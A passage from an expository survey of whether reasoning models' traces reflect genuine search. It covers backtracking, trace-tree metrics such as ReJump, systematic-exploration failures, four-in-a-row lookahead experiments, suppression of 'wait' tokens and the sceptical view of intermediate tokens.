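But the origin of a procedure does not determine whether a system carries it out. A program that runs A* is searching even if its programmer copied the algorithm from a textbook. The *Stream of Search* models learned to search by imitating 12 programs, and after further training they solved some problems that all 12 had failed on. If a model writes down an attempt, correctly works out that the attempt fails, and chooses the next one because of that failure, it has searched, even if it learned every part of the routine from examples.

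It matters whether the model copied the procedure of returning to an earlier state and choosing differently, or only the word "wait", which often accompanies it. Experiments with corrupted traces cannot fully separate the two, because a trace with wrong numbers still shows when to stop, where to go back to and what kind of alternative to try.

Xiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tian Ye and colleagues inserted wrong steps into correct solutions, each followed by a backtracking marker and the right step. Training on solutions with wrong steps inserted at a rate of 50% raised a small model's accuracy on hard problems from 78% to 94%. The model evidently learned something useful from these errors, even though no search had produced them. It may have learned to undo its own mistakes or just to make fewer of them, and accuracy alone does not show which.

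Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the copied form of backtracking helps the model reach its answer either. In the maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues, models wrote traces about the wrong maze and still produced correct plans. R1's answer is also separate from its trace, so its format has the same weakness. On a hard mathematics problem, R1 probably needs some of its written steps, but it may not need the branches it abandons.

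Backtracking phrases are weaker evidence of search if the model learned them by imitation. If a model had never seen reflective text and began to write "this fails, so I'll try something else", the simplest explanation would be that it had evaluated a branch. But R1 learned from traces that DeepSeek had selected and edited to include reflection, so it would write such phrases whether or not it was searching. Its next steps are better evidence, particularly whether it returns to an earlier state it actually reached and takes a branch it has not tried.

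## The structure of real reasoning traces

Finding out whether a model returns to an earlier state and takes a new branch is slow when its trace runs to thousands of words, so researchers convert traces into trees that they can measure and compare. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a trace as a tree of partial solutions in which each node builds on the one above it. It also records the order in which the model visited the nodes and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. In calculation the model works out a step, in verification it goes back to check one, and in backtracking it goes back to one to continue differently from there. The labels distinguish verification from backtracking even when the model writes "wait" before both.

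### Turning prose into a tree

One of Zeng and colleagues' examples is an invented trace for the numbers 3, 8, 9 and 12. The solver computes 9 − 3 = 6, tries 12 − 6, and gives up because the 8 is left over. It returns to 9 − 3, computes 12 − 8 = 4, and adds 6 and 4 to get 10. Then it multiplies them instead to get 24 and goes over the solution once more. The search tree has three leaves, one for each attempt, and the solver makes 11 moves through it.

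| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution count | Leaves of the tree, including abandoned attempts | 3 |
| Jump distance | Average number of links between one attempt and the next | 2.5 |
| Success rate | Share of attempts that are correct | 1 of 3 |
| Verification rate | Share of moves that check an earlier step | 4 of 11 |
| Overthinking rate | Share of attempts made after the first correct one | 0 |
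| Forgetting rate | Share of traces in which the model works out the same attempt again | No forgetting |

Jump distance is the most informative of these measures about search. A complete attempt at the Game of 24 takes three moves, so two complete attempts are 2 links apart in the search tree if they differ only in the last move, 4 if they share only the first, and 6 if they share none. A model with an average near 6 is starting over each time, while one with an average near 2 is changing only the last move.

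Despite its name, the overthinking rate does not cover repeated checking. A model that finds the right answer and then checks it ten times scores zero, because checks count as verification, not as new attempts.

Zeng and colleagues use another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to convert each trace, extracting the tree in one pass and the moves in another. To test the conversion, they designed 82 trees of 4 to 20 nodes for the Game of 24, had Gemini write a trace to match each one, and corrected the traces by hand. When Gemini converted these traces back, its trees had an average similarity of 0.94 to the originals, which for a 20-node tree means about one node added or missing. The pattern of moves matched equally well.

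This test is easier than real use because Gemini wrote the traces itself from a known tree, and another model's prose is probably harder to convert. The similarity score also doesn't measure what the nodes contain, so a tree with the right shape but the wrong numbers would get a perfect score.

The human check of real traces on the competition problems in MATH-500 is a better guide. People judged a single conversion correct for 81% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and 80% of QwQ-32B's. At least one of three conversions was correct for 90% and 94% of the traces, respectively, but nobody can tell which one without reading the trace. With a single conversion, about one tree in five contains a mistake, which is tolerable for averages over hundreds of traces but a poor basis for a claim about one trace. Results about forgetting need particular caution, since the 2025 version of *ReJump* reports that the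 method classified it correctly in only 89% of the constructed traces.

The instructions to Gemini also affect the trees. For mathematics, Gemini is told to start a new branch only where an approach is explicitly abandoned and to merge small algebraic steps into larger ones, so the tree shows changes of plan but misses brief detours. For the Game of 24, each node is an exact expression, so the trees are more detailed. Other researchers have built trees from four-in-a-row games and Go problems, where code can check every position.

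Even an accurate tree cannot show whether the failure of one attempt influenced the next.

### Similar scores from different searches

Zeng and colleagues applied the method to five reasoning models whose traces they could read. These are the shares of problems solved at the first response:

| Model | MATH-500 | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta | 83% | 97% |
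| QwQ-32B | 79% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 58% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 51% | 76% |

All five models made far more attempts on the Game of 24 than on MATH-500, and those attempts differed more from one another. Most MATH-500 problems have only one or two sensible routes, so a model that adapts its search to the problem should show this pattern.

R1 and Grok had similar scores but reached them differently. R1 made more attempts and jumped further between them, while a larger share of Grok's attempts were correct. On the puzzle 3, 11, 11 and 12, Claude, Grok and R1 all answered (3 − 11 ÷ 11) × 12. Claude and Grok went straight to this expression, and Grok then checked it. R1 first tried other combinations, such as (11 + 11) + 12 ÷ 3 = 26, and found the answer on its 21st move. Only R1's trace contains a search, which a reader could not tell from the answers alone.

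Claude's low scores may be due to a limit on the length of its responses. According to the 2025 version, the researchers limited Claude to 1,048 tokens because longer responses were slow and expensive, and it solved every Game of 24 puzzle when they raised the limit to 10,000. The lower limit left little room to deliberate, which may also explain why Zeng and colleagues describe Claude's reasoning as the least deliberate of the five.

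On the Game of 24, R1 solved 98% of the puzzles, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model prompted to show its working, solved 73%. The share of attempts that were correct was about the same for both models. R1 did better because it made more attempts, and more varied ones, before it answered. A model that searched would gain in this way, but so would one that kept guessing and checked each guess.

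Zeng and colleagues also used jump distance to choose between traces. They generated three traces for each puzzle and kept the one with the longest jumps. On the Game of 24, this raised QwQ's score from 76% with majority voting to 82%, and Phi's from 77% to 84%. Choosing the longest trace, or the one with the most attempts, did not improve the scores. On 6 × 6 Sudoku and ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, they instead kept the trace with the shortest jumps. Grok's score rose from 91% to 96% on Sudoku and from 31% to 38% on ZebraLogic.

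These opposite results fit the earlier finding by Tian Qin and colleagues that fresh attempts suit a three-move puzzle and backtracking suits Sudoku. But the short jumps in Sudoku may simply mark traces in which the model made no mistakes and so had no other attempts to jump between.

A model that learns from another's reasoning traces picks up the pattern of trying, checking and going back more readily than the accuracy. Zeng and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on R1's output. On MATH-500, the similarity of its moves to R1's rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but the similarity of its trees barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. The trained model explored and checked more, as R1 does, but its attempts were no more likely to be right. Adding more of R1's traces to a prompt as examples also made the pattern of moves more like R1's without consistently improving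 accuracy.

### Why counting "wait" is not enough

Building trees requires a capable model to process every trace, so many studies count phrases instead. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) used a fixed list of phrases, such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively", to do this for models that predict the product of a chemical reaction. They call the count a surface measure, suitable only for comparing conditions.

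Their results support the warning. Qwen3-8B used at least one of the phrases in every trace but predicted only 1.2% of the products correctly. Aneesh and colleagues then trained it on traces from a stronger model, Kimi K3, of which only 11% contained such a phrase. After this training, it used one in 13% of its traces and predicted 31% of the products correctly. Further training on its own correct outputs raised accuracy to 43% and hardly changed how often it used the phrases.

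They also asked the student to consider alternatives before answering. It used the phrases about 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve. A short instruction can evidently make a model sound as if it is reconsidering more, without any useful reconsideration. Counting phrases can also miss search that is there, as with the Qwen model that learned to list its Countdown attempts without comment.

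### What systematic exploration requires

Both trees and phrase counts describe a trace without judging it. Lu and colleagues offer a standard for judging. A trace is a systematic exploration if it has three properties:

1. Validity: each state is directly reachable from the one before it.
2. Effectiveness: the trace reaches at least one goal.
3. Necessity: no state is superfluous. Removing any part of the trace would make the rest invalid or lose a goal or a dead end.

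In the Game of 24, a trace that backtracks is valid only under a generous reading that counts returning to an earlier state as a move. Adding 13 and 13 turns 10, 13 and 13 into 10 and 26, but no legal move reverses that step.

The effectiveness requirement is more problematic. Suppose a solver works through 1,000 of the 1,152 routes in a puzzle without a mistake or a repeat, but runs out of tokens just before the only solution. It fails the definition despite its careful search. A solver also fails if it tries every combination of 1, 1, 1 and 1 and correctly reports that none makes 24, although this is a proper outcome of systematic search. But a model that writes 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24 meets all three requirements, even if it was guessing and would not have known what to try next if the guess had failed.

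Being systematic is a property of a procedure, which includes what the solver would do if its current path failed. One successful trace may never show that. It makes more sense to judge separately whether the solver reached a goal. The solver that ran out of tokens then passes, apart from the unfinished path at the end, and the validity and necessity criteria still identify real faults.

Lu and colleagues looked for these faults in six models on eight tasks. The tasks were counting an item in a sequence, finding the maximum in a sliding window, counting islands on a grid, computing the edit distance between two strings, clustering points, factorising numbers, listing the distinct orderings of a list with repeated items, and the Game of 24. They told the models to write each step in a fixed format so a program could compare the trace with a correct procedure.

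| Category | Failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | The model considers a state outside the problem, for example by using a number twice |
| | Procedure omission | It skips part of the space or stops early |
| | Incorrect backtracking | It returns to the wrong state or restores the state wrongly |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | It repeats a state or attempt it has already explored |
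| | Infinite self-loop | It repeats the same few steps without end |
| Evaluation error | State staleness | It reasons from a state that has since changed |
| | Execution error | It miscalculates or looks up the wrong item |
| | Unfaithful conclusion | Its answer does not match its trace |

Some of these failures count more strongly against search than others. Boundary violations, incorrect backtracking, stale states and miscalculations all violate the condition that the states be real. Skipping part of the space only makes a search incomplete. An unfaithful conclusion doesn't affect the exploration, but it means the answer doesn't follow from it.

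Some tasks are also better tests of search than others. Counting the letters in a string involves no choice between alternatives, so a model that loses its place has followed a procedure badly, which is weak evidence about how it searches. The Game of 24 and listing orderings are much closer to the kind of search at issue.

### One attempt, several times over

Given 12, 13, 2 and 8 in the Game of 24, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 and correctly got 19. After some other attempts, it tried 12 + 13 + 2 − 8, the same sum in a different order. Later it went back to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, noted that this was not 24, made further attempts, and then tried the same expression again. It repeated the expression even though its earlier rejections were still in its context. *ReJump* would flag this trace for forgetting.

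Claude still reached a correct answer, 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). The repeats wasted tokens but did no other harm, because Claude also kept trying new expressions. The process was a search, though an inefficient one, like hill climbing with restarts.

QwQ-32B did much worse on the same four numbers. It alternated about 90 times between two partial expressions, each with "something" in place of a missing number, until it ran out of tokens without giving an answer. This loop was no longer a search, because failure did not change what the model wrote next.

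Lu and colleagues' numerical results come from the task of listing orderings. The share of all distinct orderings that each model found fell as the lists grew, for all six models, and it fell sooner for the smaller ones. Their formula for skipped branches predicts this kind of decline, but token limits could also have caused some of it. Seven different items have 5,040 orderings, which would take more than 35,000 tokens to write out at one token per item. The three open models that the researchers ran themselves had a limit of 32,768 tokens, so even a perfectly systematic program with the same limit could not have listed every ordering.

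### Leaving too early and returning too often

Lu and colleagues also noticed that a model would drop a promising line of reasoning halfway and start an unrelated one, but they could not define this fault well enough to measure it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call it *underthinking*. They found that o1-like models switched approach more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Lowering the probability of words that signal a switch improved accuracy without retraining, which suggests that at least some of the abandoned lines were worth pursuing.

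Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe nearly the opposite habit in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They found that R1 *ruminates*, repeatedly returning to framings of the problem it has already examined, which hinders its exploration of new ones.

A search algorithm has a rule for when to leave a path and where to go next, so it avoids both faults or commits them predictably, while a reasoning model has to decide each time. Neither study shows that switching or returning is bad in itself. The opposite results for the Game of 24 and Sudoku suggest that the right amount depends on how much progress a switch loses.

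The timing of revisions is informative too. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 traces in which Qwen3-8B worked on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 100 traces per problem. They treated each line of a trace as a segment and had the same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, score how strongly each segment reconsidered or retracted earlier work. Two or more such segments starting within 500 words of each other formed a *burst*. With a moderate threshold for what counts as backtracking, the results for the 2024 problems were as follows:

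| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the first backtrack | About 2,000 words | About 3,000 words |
| Chance that a segment in the last 5% of the trace is a backtrack | 4–5% | 21–25% |
| Bursts per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
| Share of backtracks that fall within bursts | 70–73% | 92–93% |

Nearly all the correct traces contained some backtracking at this threshold, and it usually began earlier than in the wrong traces. Unlike the correct traces, the wrong ones still contained revisions at the end. Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are compatible with good reasoning, while late clusters of repairs suggest that the reasoning is going wrong. They found the same contrast in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

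The averages don't show that late bursts cause wrong answers, because they pool all the problems, and hard problems both supply more of the wrong traces and give a model more to reconsider. In a correct trace, the model has usually settled on its answer by the last 5%, so it has little left to revise. Length alone also separates correct from wrong traces fairly well. Discarding the 30% of traces that ran over 12,000 words raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73% to 81%.

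One of Rezazadeh and Davoodi's examples shows that a burst can be good reasoning. The task was to find a number whose fourth power plus one is divisible by 17². The model wrote the number as 2 + 17*t* and derived an equation that had −16 on the right-hand side and no solution. Over the next few lines, it identified a contradiction with a theorem that guarantees a solution, raised the possibility of an earlier mistake, and concluded that the mistake must be in its expansion of (2 + 17*t*)⁴ + 1. This was correct, because 2⁴ + 1 is 17, so the right-hand side should have been −17.

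The scoring counts these lines as a burst of fairly severe backtracking in a wrong trace, and the model went on to answer 134 when the correct answer was 110. Still, the model evaluated a result, found a contradiction and went back to the step responsible. That is closer to what search requires than a trace in which the model never backtracks and misses its mistake. The late bursts in wrong traces may contain many such moments along with aimless backtracking, and counting backtracks doesn't distinguish between them.

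### Testing the parts separately, and comparing models with people

When a trace goes wrong, it is often unclear whether the model misjudged a state or judged it correctly and then made a bad move. *FINEREASON* (2025) uses logic puzzles to test these skills separately. In *state checking*, the model decides whether a partly solved puzzle can still be solved. In *state transition*, it chooses the next valid state, which may mean going back. State checking corresponds to the evaluator in Tree of Thoughts, and state transition corresponds roughly to the controller. The tests can show whether a model has the skills that search needs, but not whether it uses them together in its own traces, where it isn't given a clean description of the current state.

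*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 171,485 traces from language models with 54 records of people thinking aloud. People more often nested one subproblem inside another and monitored their own progress, while models relied more on simple forward steps. The gap was widest on loosely defined problems. If this is right, the models most lack a view of the whole search, which would help explain both underthinking and rumination.

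However, the comparison has only fifty-four human records, which cannot cover much of the variety in how people reason. These records are also spoken, whereas the models' traces are written. People leave out much of what they think, so a spoken record may look tidier than the search behind it.

### How far the findings apply to newer models

Most of these findings concern models from late 2024 and 2025. The trees come from R1, QwQ-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and their contemporaries, and the most advanced model that Lu and colleagues tested was OpenAI's o3. The 6,000 AIME traces are from a study published in May 2026, but Qwen3-8B, which produced them, is a small model from 2025.

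Aneesh and colleagues give two possible reasons why backtracking phrases are scarce in the traces of Kimi K3, a 2026 model. They had asked it for concise traces in a fixed format, and they had shown it the correct product, which left it little to search for. The low count therefore may not mean that newer models backtrack less, and these traces don't show how Kimi K3 works on a hard problem whose answer it doesn't know.

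Better evidence will be hard to get for the leading commercial models. Zeng and colleagues could include only models whose reasoning they could read, which ruled out Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they used to build the trees. If a developer publishes only a summary of the reasoning, a tree built from it would show the structure of the summary rather than that of the full reasoning.

Some of the older findings are probably out of date in their details. With a higher token limit, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every Game of 24 puzzle, so repeated attempts no longer hurt a strong model much on problems of that size. The decline on larger problems most needs a new test. A stronger model could solve larger problems before failing while still searching in the same disorganised way, and only tests on much larger problems would distinguish this from better-organised search.

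## Whether the explored branches decide the answer

Researchers use two methods to test whether the branches in a trace decide the answer, because the trace's structure alone cannot show this. They predict the model's choice from the branches it wrote and check which parts of the tree are needed for the prediction, or they change the trace and check whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues did both in their study of four-in-a-row.

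### Twenty-seven models at four-in-a-row

Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to line up four wins. Chen and colleagues chose this game partly because it probably appears online less often than chess, so a model is less likely to play from memory. Psychologists had also modelled how people play it.

The tournament had 27 entrants, with different reasoning-effort settings of the same model counted separately. Every pair played four games, 1,404 in all. For 13 entrants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the developers release only summaries of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the 9,696 traces of the other 14, which include OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

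GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered making, the second holds the opponent's replies, and so on. To check the conversion, a person built trees by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5's tree was identical to the hand-built one in 75% of cases and had the same depth in 98.6%. GPT-5 was less reliable at deeper levels, recovering 97% of the first-level moves but 84% of the fourth-level ones.

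The trees were shallow, with each model's average depth falling between 1.00 and 3.48 plies (a ply is one move by one player). The mean across models was 1.78, so a typical trace barely reached the opponent's reply. Van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated a depth of 4 to 6 plies for people playing the same game, with experts looking further ahead. But they inferred these depths from people's moves, using a model that assumes tree search, whereas Chen and colleagues read the language models' depths from text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison less certain.

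Models that wrote larger trees won more games. When Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from depth and breadth together, breadth (the number of first moves considered) was a significant predictor (*p* = 0.0025) and depth was not (*p* = 0.82). But there were only 14 entrants, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so these data cannot cleanly separate the two effects.

GPT-OSS-120B allows a closer comparison, because the same model wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium effort. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that search improves play. However, the extra branches may not explain the gain, because high effort also gives the model more tokens for everything else, including reading the board correctly.

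### Predicting the move from the tree

To find out which parts of the tree mattered, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from a tree. All the rules score a board position *s* with a formula, *h*(*s*), which counts unblocked patterns such as three in a row, gives credit for central pieces, and subtracts the same features for the opponent. The researchers fitted the formula's weights to each language model's moves.

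The *full-tree* rule scores the last position in each line and backs up the values by minimax, taking the lowest at the opponent's turns and the highest at the model's own. The *myopic* rule scores only the position immediately after each candidate first move. A *discount* rule mixes the two:

*V*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*) × *h*(*s*) + *γ* × (the lowest or highest *V* among the positions that follow *s*)

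At the end of a line, *V*(*s*) equals *h*(*s*). Setting *γ* to 0 gives the myopic rule, and 1 gives the full-tree rule.

Suppose a trace considers moves A and B, which lead to positions scoring 6 and 3. It then considers two replies to A, which would leave scores of 2 and −4, and one reply to B, which would leave 1. The opponent would answer A with the reply that leaves −4, so

*V*(A) = (1 − *γ*) × 6 + *γ* × (−4) = 6 − 10*γ*

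*V*(B) = (1 − *γ*) × 3 + *γ* × 1 = 3 − 2*γ*

The predicted probability of each move is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value:

| Rule | *V*(A) | *V*(B) | Predicted chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, *γ* = 0 | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| Discount, *γ* = 0.2 | 4 | 2.6 | 80% |
| Discount, *γ* = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Full-tree, *γ* = 1 | −4 | 1 | 0.7% |

The prediction switches to B once *γ* exceeds 0.375.

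The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough data. When the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone predicted the move on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule alone on 512. The best-fitting *γ* was close to zero for every entrant. For human players, by contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted moves better.

A rule that ignored the trace and scored every legal move did worse than the myopic rule. The list of moves a model considered therefore helps to predict its choice, especially when the list has only two or three moves, because selecting those moves is then much of the decision.

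Chen and colleagues also tested whether their method could distinguish the full-tree and myopic rules by generating artificial choices from each. The fitting identified the correct rule in both cases for 12 of the 13 entrants. They then replaced the pattern features with general counts of pieces in every possible line of four. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every entrant, but *γ* rose to 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of them. A value of 0.44 would be enough to change the choice in the example above, so the claim that all the models ignore deeper positions entirely is too strong.

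The name "myopic" can also mislead, because the formula accounts for some immediate threats without looking ahead. It penalises a move that leaves the opponent with an open three-in-a-row. A model that writes "if I play elsewhere, they complete four" may arrive at the same blocking move as the formula. Entrants whose choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

A more serious difficulty is that the trees are uneven. The 140 trees built by hand contain 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so at least three-quarters of the first moves have no reply beneath them. The full-tree rule scores an unexplored move right after the model plays it, but scores an explored move after the opponent's reply, when the position usually looks worse. The rule may therefore score too low the moves that the model examined most closely, which are probably its leading candidates. The fitted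 weights may offset some of this, but a model that looked ahead only to confirm that its leading candidate was safe could still appear myopic in this comparison. The results are better evidence that the models do not calculate full-tree values than that they do not use lookahead.

### Deleting branches from the trace

Chen and colleagues then edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its role, the first move it concerned and the depth of every move it simulated. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the model the shortened trace as its own reasoning, and had it submit a move without further reasoning. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision so that the model could not copy the move from them.

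| Text deleted | Moves that changed, chosen branch edited | Moves that changed, largest unchosen branch edited |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0–2.1% (no branch edited) | |
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As above, but restoring paragraphs that simulate only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but also restoring paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

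Deleting the branch that analyzed the chosen move changed the models' choice in many cases, so the text does affect the decision. But the models still chose the same move in 40% to 68% of cases. They still had the board and the initial survey of threats, which were evidently often enough to arrive at the same move.

The near-zero figures for unchosen branches are less informative than they look. If a perfect search program had already found that A was better than B, deleting its analysis of B would not change its choice either. A rejected branch influences the decision while the model is comparing moves, but this experiment edits the trace after the comparison is over.

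Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each move drives the choice. Once the shallow paragraphs are restored, the deeper ones add very little. However, a paragraph that names only the first move can also contain a verdict, such as "this looks strongest", that the model may have reached by looking deeper in paragraphs that are still deleted. The experiment shows that the written verdict is enough to produce the move, but not how the model reached that verdict.

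The two groups of paragraphs restored in the last row also exclude any that simulate moves by both players, such as "if I play here, they block there", and any that go three plies deep. A stricter test would delete the deep analysis as soon as the model had written it and let the model write the rest of the trace afresh. If the verdicts then stayed the same, there would be much stronger evidence that the deeper branches don't decide the answer.

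### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

As possible explanations, Chen and colleagues suggest that transformers may be bad at passing values up a tree whose parts are scattered through a long text, or that the models have learned simpler rules, such as responding to obvious threats. They also suggest that ignoring deep predictions may be sensible if those predictions are unreliable. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of updating the board correctly after each simulated move. After four moves it has the right board only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, so a direct judgement of the next position may be a better guide.

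If this last explanation is right, deeper branches should matter more to a model that simulates more accurately. The chess model that Schultz and colleagues trained fits this pattern, since it simulated moves almost perfectly and gained from searching deeper. But its training also included explicit examples of value backup, which may be missing from the training of general reasoning models.

All of this evidence comes from one game, as Chen and colleagues point out, and from models whose full traces they could read. The result would be hard to extend to the Game of 24, where a successful branch is itself the answer. Most other intervention studies use mathematics, where the model may need intermediate results from the trace.

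### Suppressing "wait"

If abandoned attempts and second looks are essential, a model should do worse when it cannot write the words that introduce them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested this by making such words almost impossible to generate. Their list included "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as ordinary words such as "but", "however", "another" and "check". Accuracy on three sets of competition problems changed as follows:

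| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a change of two or three points is less than one problem per run. The safest reading is that accuracy hardly changed while the traces became shorter. The reasoning as a whole was still necessary, since QwQ's score on AIME 2025 fell from 67% to 40% and Qwen3-32B's from 67% to 20% when Wang and colleagues used a prompt that tells the model to skip its reasoning.

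Suppressing the words did not stop the models from reconsidering. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false root of an equation and checked its solution against the original equations. The unrestricted trace had derived essentially the same algebra five times, and suppressing the words removed this repetition. The experiment therefore shows that models can do without the phrases and some of what follows them. It provides little evidence about whether a model could solve problems without trying alternatives.

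Removing the words hurt the smaller, distilled Qwen3 models more, lowering their accuracy by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that the removal disrupts the pattern of reasoning these models learned to imitate. If so, a phrase that a model learned by copying can still become part of how it solves problems.

### Whether later reflection changes the first answer

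In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a model has produced an answer in its trace. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marked answers. The paper calls the text between one candidate and the next a *reflection*.

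More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a correct answer was followed by another correct answer, or a wrong answer by the same wrong answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure is partly expected of good models, because if most first answers are correct, most checks should confirm them. The share of wrong first answers that the model later fixes is more informative, and an experiment on Qwen3-8B gives a rough estimate. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to recognise candidate answers and stopped the model at the first one. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and responses became about 30% shorter. Later reflection had therefore corrected a net total of about 3.8 of the 19.1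 wrong answers per hundred problems, or one in five. The true share could be lower, because the detector sometimes stops the model too soon.

Reflection also seems to help more as training material than as a way to correct answers. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces at each candidate answer from the first to the sixth, then fine-tuned two models on each version with equal numbers of training tokens. Accuracy was about 4 points higher with traces cut at the sixth candidate than with those cut at the first. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from corrections. Including more traces with successful corrections did not make the models better at correcting themselves. After reinforcement learning, first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points in two other models, while the benefit from later reflection grew by at most 0.3 points.

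These results concern checking more than search. Kang and colleagues count everything before the first candidate answer as forward reasoning, even if the model tries three approaches there and abandons two. On hard problems the first candidate came later in the trace, which leaves more room for such exploration. Their findings would also fit a model that searched thoroughly and then checked its answer ten times.

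### Measuring the effect of each step

A more detailed method assigns a causal score to every step, including those before the first answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, stop the trace after a given step, ask for the result, and measure the model's confidence in the answer it gave after its full trace. They then change the numbers in the step slightly and measure the confidence again. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once after altering the numbers in those steps too. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two effects:

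score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The second test is for steps that repeat information available elsewhere. The model may not need such a step when everything else is correct, but may rely on it when other steps contain errors.

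Zhao and colleagues call steps with very little effect *decorative*. On the MATH problems, about 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered earlier numbers but left a correct self-check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

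Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps barely lowered accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps lowered it quickly, so some of the written content clearly does affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues could also make a model follow a self-check it would otherwise ignore, and correct an earlier error, by adding a particular pattern to the network's internal activity.

The score misses some of what a branch can contribute to a search. If a model tries 4 + 9, reaches a dead end and moves on to 13 − 9, changing a number in the dead end may leave it a dead end. The step would then score low, even though its failure was the reason for trying the other move. Because the model has to answer immediately after the altered step, the test also misses any effect on what it would have explored next. Early steps may also score low because the model has little confidence in the final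 answer at that point, whatever the step contains. Removing low-scoring steps from a finished trace has the same limitation as deleting a rejected move in four-in-a-row, because the successful branch is already there and the model no longer has to find it.

### The argument against reading traces as reasoning

The strongest statement of the sceptical view is a position paper from ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking" is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and may mislead researchers. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens".

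Much of the evidence comes from the maze experiments, in which training on irrelevant traces worked as well as training on correct ones, or better. In question answering, models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct answers similarly outperformed models fine-tuned on correct traces. In studies with human readers, people found DeepSeek-R1's long traces the least interpretable, although those traces were the most useful for training other models. Showing people a trace also made them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

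Trace length can also be a misleading sign of how much search a problem requires. One model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces when the start and goal lay in open space, sometimes continuing until it reached its length limit. A* would need very little search on such a problem.

Kambhampati and colleagues also reject the idea of an "aha moment". They argue that a person who says "aha" may have had a sudden change of mental state, but a language model has no such state, and its next pass differs only in having one more token to read. This is a good reason to be careful with the term, but it isn't evidence against search. The backtrack marker in Pan and colleagues' SAT solver is also just one token, yet it redirects the search. A token's effect depends on what the model has learned to do with it.

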